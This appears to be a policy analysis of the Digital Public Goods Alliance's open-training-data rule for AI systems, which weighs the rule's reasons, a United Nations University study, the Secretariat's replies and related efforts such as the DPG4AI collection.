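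The DPGA's published rules do not make clear whether this system qualifies. Mirón Torres writes that "all data used in an AI system must be open and available". Read literally, this includes the base model's data, because the base model's weights are part of the system. The interim rule that DPGA staff posted in iperdomo's GitHub thread in 2023 supports this reading, since under it developers were expected to train using only open datasets. However, the wiki makes it optional to name the model that the developer fine-tuned. Reviewers cannot check the base model's data without knowing which model it is, which suggests that the data rule does not cover that data.

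The stricter reading fits the purpose of the rule better. Under the looser one, a developer could take a language model trained on billions of undisclosed words, fine-tune it on 500 openly licensed questions and answers, and meet the data requirement by publishing only those 500. Nobody could use them to investigate most of what the model had learned. But the stricter reading also excludes any system built on a base model with closed data, and a small agency can rarely afford to train its own large model. The DPGA could settle which reading applies by adding a sentence to the Standard and a mandatory field for the base model.

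### Recognised software that adds AI

The data rule applies to products that seek recognition as AI systems. Software that already has recognition can add AI features, and the DPGA gives the Community Health Toolkit as an example. The toolkit is open-source software for frontline health workers, maintained by the non-profit Medic. Its certificate, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Community Health Toolkit* (2022), lists it in the open software category and states that recognition applies to "the core solution".

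In October 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance published a case study on how the toolkit's team is adopting AI while still complying with the Standard, an approach the DPGA calls "AI-ready". The team starts from the problems of health workers with heavy workloads and little supervision or decision support, and it wants AI to support these workers and local developers, not replace them. Medic's *The years before the model* similarly puts understanding a health worker's day before choosing the technology.

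These principles are sensible, but they differ from the requirements for an AI system. The toolkit's recognition as software does not show that anyone has released the training data or weights behind an AI feature a clinic uses with it. A health ministry that cares about this would need to ask about the feature separately.

The boundary between software and AI systems is not very clear. The DPGA's definition of an AI system includes machine-based systems that make recommendations, which could describe a health app that suggests which patients to refer. If the app stays in the software category, the platform independence rule is more relevant. The 2021 version of the Standard applied this rule to "mandatory dependencies", so an AI feature that clinics can switch off or replace would probably not threaten the app's recognition, even if the feature's training data were closed.

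The crop-disease agency might have a similar option. It could submit the phone app as open software and let users plug in their choice of classifier, including the original one trained on all 20,000 photographs. The app might then gain recognition as long as it worked with an open alternative, but that recognition would not cover the closed classifier.

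## How few systems qualify, and the dispute over open training data

In July 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed 243 digital public goods, of which three, or just over 1%, were AI systems. The Registry had 259 entries by November, but the Alliance's home page, which gives that total, does not show how many are AI systems. The three listed in July have probably all passed the current rules, which took effect in May 2025. Recognition lasts a year, so any system approved before the change would have been due for renewal by July 2026.

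The count seems to conflict with the United Nations University report, published a month earlier. In the foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala writes that no AI system had yet gained formal recognition. Stinckwich and colleagues, who wrote the report, say that "very few" systems meet the Standard, as does the Asian Development Bank in its announcement of the study (ADB, 2026). They add that the Secretariat had found no fully compliant system as of 2025, and that a few submissions were under tentative review late that year. The most likely explanation is that some of these submissions gained recognition in the first half of 2026 and the foreword relied on older information.

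Stinckwich and colleagues suspect that the open-data rule is a major reason for the low number. That seems likely, but the count alone does not prove it. The submissions under review in late 2025 also raised unresolved questions about evidence on harm. It is also unclear how many developers applied. Those who cannot publish their data have little reason to apply, and others may see little benefit in a label that brings no funding.

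### Does each reason require all the data?

In October 2024, just after the OSAID appeared, Nordhaug acknowledged that requiring open training data could mean fewer recognised AI systems. She defended the rule mainly by arguing that the requirements of SDG relevance, platform independence and "do no harm" set digital public goods apart from other open-source products, and that all three depend on the training data. Gimpel and Mirón Torres repeated this argument in June 2026, adding that a more permissive rule would gradually weaken those requirements.

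The argument is weakest for SDG relevance. A ministry deciding whether the maize forecaster could help its farmers needs to know which regions, seasons and kinds of farm the 500 records cover, and a good datasheet would list these. The ministry could use the full records to check the datasheet, but the Standard requires applicants only to explain how their product advances the Goals.

Platform independence is a better reason to require the training data. If the agency publishes its weights under an open licence, others can keep running and adapting the forecaster even if the agency closes. But they cannot rebuild it without the records, for example to leave out seasons from before the local climate changed. A description of the data might be enough if they could collect similar records from other farms, but not for a model trained on 20 years of hospital records, which nobody else could collect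 again. Platform independence therefore requires the data itself, at least for users with the computing power to retrain the model.

The main weakness of a description for preventing harm is that it covers only what its author thought to include. A developer who has not noticed a faulty rain gauge will not mention it in the datasheet. An independent reviewer needs to examine the records to find such errors, but could do so under controlled access, without the developer publishing anything. Publishing some data is also harmful in itself. Stephanie Hung and Antonio Zaballos of the Asian Development Bank make this point in their foreword to the United Nations University report, warning that full openness could increase misuse and work against the public interest.

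The best argument for full publication may be a practical one: it lets anyone who is interested audit the data. The Secretariat doesn't make this argument in either of its posts. It reviews documents and has no evident means of auditing datasets itself, so if it dropped the present rule and accepted closed data, it would have to trust the developer's description or find an auditor. Open data does not guarantee that anyone will examine it, though.

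Nordhaug also wanted to protect open data. The DPGA had recently stopped recognising datasets and content without fully open licences, and she thought that being more lenient with AI systems would undermine that decision. This goal does require all the data to be open, but it concerns incentives across the field more than the needs of any system's users. The DPGA could accept an AI system with restricted data and still refuse to recognise the dataset. Whether this would discourage other developers from publishing their data depends on how much they want the label, and the recognition of three systems is not much evidence of strong demand.

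Her last reason was caution, because the DPGA needed time to study consent, licensing and data governance, and to hear from people in the global majority (Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West). She wanted to know how much they valued open training data for building their own AI systems. This was a sensible reason to keep the rule in 2024, but it supports the rule only until the DPGA has done that work.

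Gimpel and Mirón Torres accept that the rule excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data, but they would rather develop better ways to govern data than start by relaxing the rule. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Beyond Openness* (2026) suggests easing the conflict by building smaller, specialised models on local data. Such models meet the rule more easily because there is less data to clear and publish. Their size does not help with privacy, though, because a small model that predicts complications in pregnancy is still trained on medical records.

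### What the United Nations University study found

The Asian Development Bank commissioned the study, and the university's institute in Macau carried it out with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Some participants had ties to the dispute. The bank is a DPGA member that has committed to submitting its digital products for recognition, and Mirón Torres took part in the consultations. The researchers held an expert workshop in New York in July 2025, reviewed the literature, interviewed 20 specialists, and then surveyed 37 people to see whether the themes from the interviews held more widely.

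The interviewees disagreed on whether AI needs its own definition of a digital public good. Nine wanted a separate definition, four opposed it, and seven preferred to add AI criteria to the existing one. Those in favour argued that AI systems are unpredictable and complex to train. Opponents feared fragmented rules and thought the definition should focus on benefits to people.

They also had different ideas of openness. Some took it to mean that people could use a system free of charge, and others that people could see how the developer had built every part of it. One suggested releasing a system in stages, starting with research papers and ending with the weights once its risks were better understood. Another compared digital public goods to railways and electricity, with the government guaranteeing access for everyone. A technical developer objected to any terms that would oblige users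 to consult the owner, since even "don't break the law" leaves users unsure which law applies.

Stinckwich and colleagues conclude from these answers that openness has several dimensions and comes in degrees. The interviews support this description, but they do not show that recognition should also come in degrees, because a registry can set a pass mark anywhere on a scale. The interviewee who objected to owners' terms would presumably want a strict pass mark.

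In the survey, respondents rated how essential various attributes are to an AI digital public good. "Freely accessible", meaning without interference from third parties, scored highest at 4.70 out of 5, and "free of charge" scored lowest at 4.03. People from countries less prepared to adopt AI put more weight on free use. Ratings for public benefit and SDG relevance tended to rise and fall together, as did those for access and transparency, while ratings for privacy and safeguards were linked to both groups. Respondents who rated "open-source" higher tended to rate public benefit lower.

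The survey measured opinions about importance, so the negative correlation means only that people who rated one attribute highly tended to rate the other lower. It does not show that open systems do less good. Stinckwich and colleagues read too much into the correlation when they take it as a sign that maximum openness can conflict with safe and beneficial outcomes.

The sample is also small for this kind of analysis. Even with 37 people chosen at random, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.57, which includes zero. Comparisons between regions rest on even fewer answers. The respondents were also not a random sample, because the researchers sent the survey to a network of AI experts in UN agencies, governments, universities, companies and civil society. The study covers a useful range of professional opinion, but it provides little evidence of the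 views of farmers, patients or health workers. The researchers warn against deciding such questions without the communities affected.

The study's comparison of the expert group's two papers does not depend on the sample and is probably the study's most useful part for anyone revising the Standard. The 2024 recommendations contained no specific requirement for the user participation, continuous feedback and redress that the group had called for a year earlier. The group had also preferred public verification, but it proposed that developers submit more documents without providing a way for anyone independent to verify them.

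Another gap concerns systems that several organisations assemble. Suppose one team supplies an open model, a company hosts it, and a ministry adds its own data and a chat interface. The group's test applies to the model release, so it does not settle how open the assembled service is or who must act if it gives dangerous advice. The system may also change after release. One interviewee described a system that works well at first but drifts as new data comes in, which a developer's original risk assessment cannot show. Stinckwich and colleagues accept that not all of this falls within the DPGA's mandate.

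### The proposals and the Secretariat's reply

The study ends with ten recommendations, to which Gimpel and Mirón Torres replied in June 2026.

| Proposal by Stinckwich and colleagues | Reply by Gimpel and Mirón Torres |
|---|---|
| Use the MOF to describe degrees of openness | The DPGA already uses the MOF, but with its top class as the pass mark |
| Create a route for systems whose sensitive data is available under governed access | The Standard does not allow this now; a separate DPG Maturity Framework covers governance but not gated data |
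| Require evidence that a system is ready for public-sector use, and a short set of indicators on public value and risk | Model cards, datasheets and the risk assessment already cover this |
| Build a joint support structure for governance around the DPGA | Extend existing work with members and avoid a parallel structure |
| Map who is responsible at each stage, and provide redress | This is a task for the wider field; members can help through licensing, procurement and signals of how others may use their data |
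| Provide public-interest computing, and tie funding and renewal to reports on outcomes | Development banks, donors and governments should help to fund computing; the DPGA favours small, local models |
| Support local-language data and local capacity to evaluate AI | The Standard does not require localisation, but the DPGA's new AI collection takes local needs into account |

Both sides use the MOF to describe systems and disagree only about whether it should also decide recognition. Describing degrees of openness would add little to the Registry under the present rule, because developers must release all of a system's data for it to be recognised. It would become useful if the DPGA lowered this threshold or published information about systems that don't meet it.

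The main conflict is over governed access. Suppose a hospital group trains a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays and lets approved outsiders examine the images on its own secure computers. A health ministry abroad could check whether the detector works for people who also have HIV, which it could not learn from a sample or datasheet that was not broken down by HIV status. But if the hospital group could refuse the request, charge a high fee or shut the service down, the ministry would have the kind of dependence on the owner that platform independence is meant to prevent. An exception would need rules on who may apply, what they may do with the data, how quickly the owner must answer, and what happens if the owner closes. A narrow exception for hosted access to a complete dataset seems easier to defend than the 2023 gradient proposal, which would also have accepted samples and synthetic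 data.

The Secretariat's reply on readiness and public value is less convincing. A model card is the developer's own account of a system at release. It does not show whether clinics use the system, whom it helps or whether it still works two years later. Gimpel and Mirón Torres also do not respond to the proposal to link renewal to outcomes, although the DPGA already reassesses every product each year and could ask for such evidence then. The extra reporting would burden small teams, so it might be wise to begin with one or two questions.

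### Where the review stands

The DPGA updated its rules for AI in 2025 and scheduled a review for a year later. The review was under way by June 2026, when Gimpel and Mirón Torres described the United Nations University study as an input to it but gave no date for a decision.

The subject came up again at the members' meeting in Paris in November. According to OKFN's *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026), the Open Knowledge Foundation planned a session there with the DPGA's standards team, the OSI and Creative Commons on putting the OSAID into practice. The agenda included privacy, verification and whether it helps to distinguish open-weight models from open-source AI. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) reports that Kazakhstan, one of the new members, will work with the Asian Development Bank and the United Nations University to test frameworks for AI-enabled digital public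 goods on its government's projects. The debate has lacked evidence from real systems about what governed access costs and whether outsiders can use it, and those tests could provide some.

The DPGA had not announced any change to the rule by the time of the meeting. The Council allowed four weeks of public comment on its 2024 proposal for AI systems and must review the comments before settling on a text, so the current rule will probably last into 2027.

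### Increasing the supply of open data

While the rule stands, the DPGA's main answer to the shortage of qualifying systems is to increase the supply of good open training data. It called on members and others to create and fund tools, case studies and training for this purpose. It lists the cost of producing and sharing data as one obstacle, and proposed an adaptable toolkit to help countries collect, extract, process and prepare data.

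The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Open Data for Public Interest AI Toolkit* lists software and other resources under four phases of the data lifecycle. It includes recognised digital public goods, products that might qualify and other open-source tools. An agriculture ministry with 30 years of paper harvest records could use such a list to find software for digitising and cleaning them.

Tools help less when a dataset's owner does not want to share it. In an update on the work, the Digital Public Goods Alliance reports that many people treat datasets as commercial assets to sell or lock away, and describes progress as "steady but slow". The crop-disease agency in the earlier example had this problem with the seed company's 2,000 photographs, which were covered by a contract that no software would have changed.

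### Protecting open data from AI companies

Owners who do publish their data may have to pay for extra traffic from AI companies' crawlers, programs that automatically copy large amounts of material from websites. This can be expensive for projects that depend on volunteers. *Navigating the Paradox of Open* (Gimpel, 2026) introduces two guides to this problem. Owners of Wikipedia, Open Food Facts, StoryWeaver and other open resources contributed to the first, which covers how to deal with AI companies and ask them to respect licences and give something back.

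The second guide, the *DPG Defence Playbook*, sorts possible defences into six layers and compares them with the Open Definition:

- laws, taxes and licences that apply outside the website, such as an excise tax on data
- paid access and login requirements
- public signals of the owner's wishes, such as a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid
- network controls, such as limits on how many requests a visitor can make
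- checks that a visitor is human, such as CAPTCHAs
- changes to the data itself, including deliberate corruption to spoil it for AI training

Some of these technical barriers suit open data better than others. A limit on requests slows crawlers, and the owner can still offer the whole dataset as a single download. A paywall around the only copy would defeat the purpose of an open licence, and corrupted data could mislead a public-health researcher as easily as an AI company. Gimpel describes technical barriers as only a first line of defence and thinks lasting solutions will have to come from law, policy and governance.

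The DPGA's rule requires a small team to publish its dataset on terms that let the largest AI companies use it too. Some communities have tried licences that require users to share benefits or that set different conditions for users in richer countries. Stinckwich and colleagues cite NOODL and Esethu as examples and report support for these licences among people who work on data governance in developing countries. Such licences probably would not meet the Open Definition, which does not let owners reserve better terms for some users.

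Owners may still require credit under the Open Definition, but AI products often fail to give it. OKFN cites research that found that more than 30% of responses from leading consumer AI tools had no attribution, and that the sources the tools did cite were inaccurate 72% of the time. At the Paris meeting, OKFN planned a session with the DPGA and others on how the Standard's indicators could encourage attribution. Better attribution would give owners recognition but would not cover their hosting costs.

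### The DPGs for AI collection

On 29 October 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance launched a curated list called DPGs for AI, or DPG4AI, at MozFest, Mozilla's festival. The Alliance's Secretariat runs it with the UN International Computing Centre, the Open Data Institute and Digital Futures Lab. The list contains digital public goods that help people build or use AI responsibly, most of which need not be AI systems.

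The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGs for AI Collection* explains that a product must first be a recognised digital public good. The organisers then look for:

- usefulness in places with few resources, or in fields that AI developers have neglected
- relevance to at least one stage of developing or using AI
- documented impact in real use, and attention to safety in the design

The first entries include data infrastructure, language datasets, safety tools, a platform for comparing models, and semantic parsers, which turn ordinary sentences into a structured form that software can process. The language datasets address a need raised in the United Nations University interviews. One government interviewee said that AI without Khmer would be useless to Cambodians, and another pointed to Pacific languages with only a few thousand speakers, which companies have little commercial reason to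 support.

The requirement for documented impact goes beyond the DPG Standard, which assesses a product's design. It gives governments and funders some of the evidence that Stinckwich and colleagues wanted, but only for products in the collection. It also favours established tools, because a new dataset may be valuable before anyone has had time to use it.
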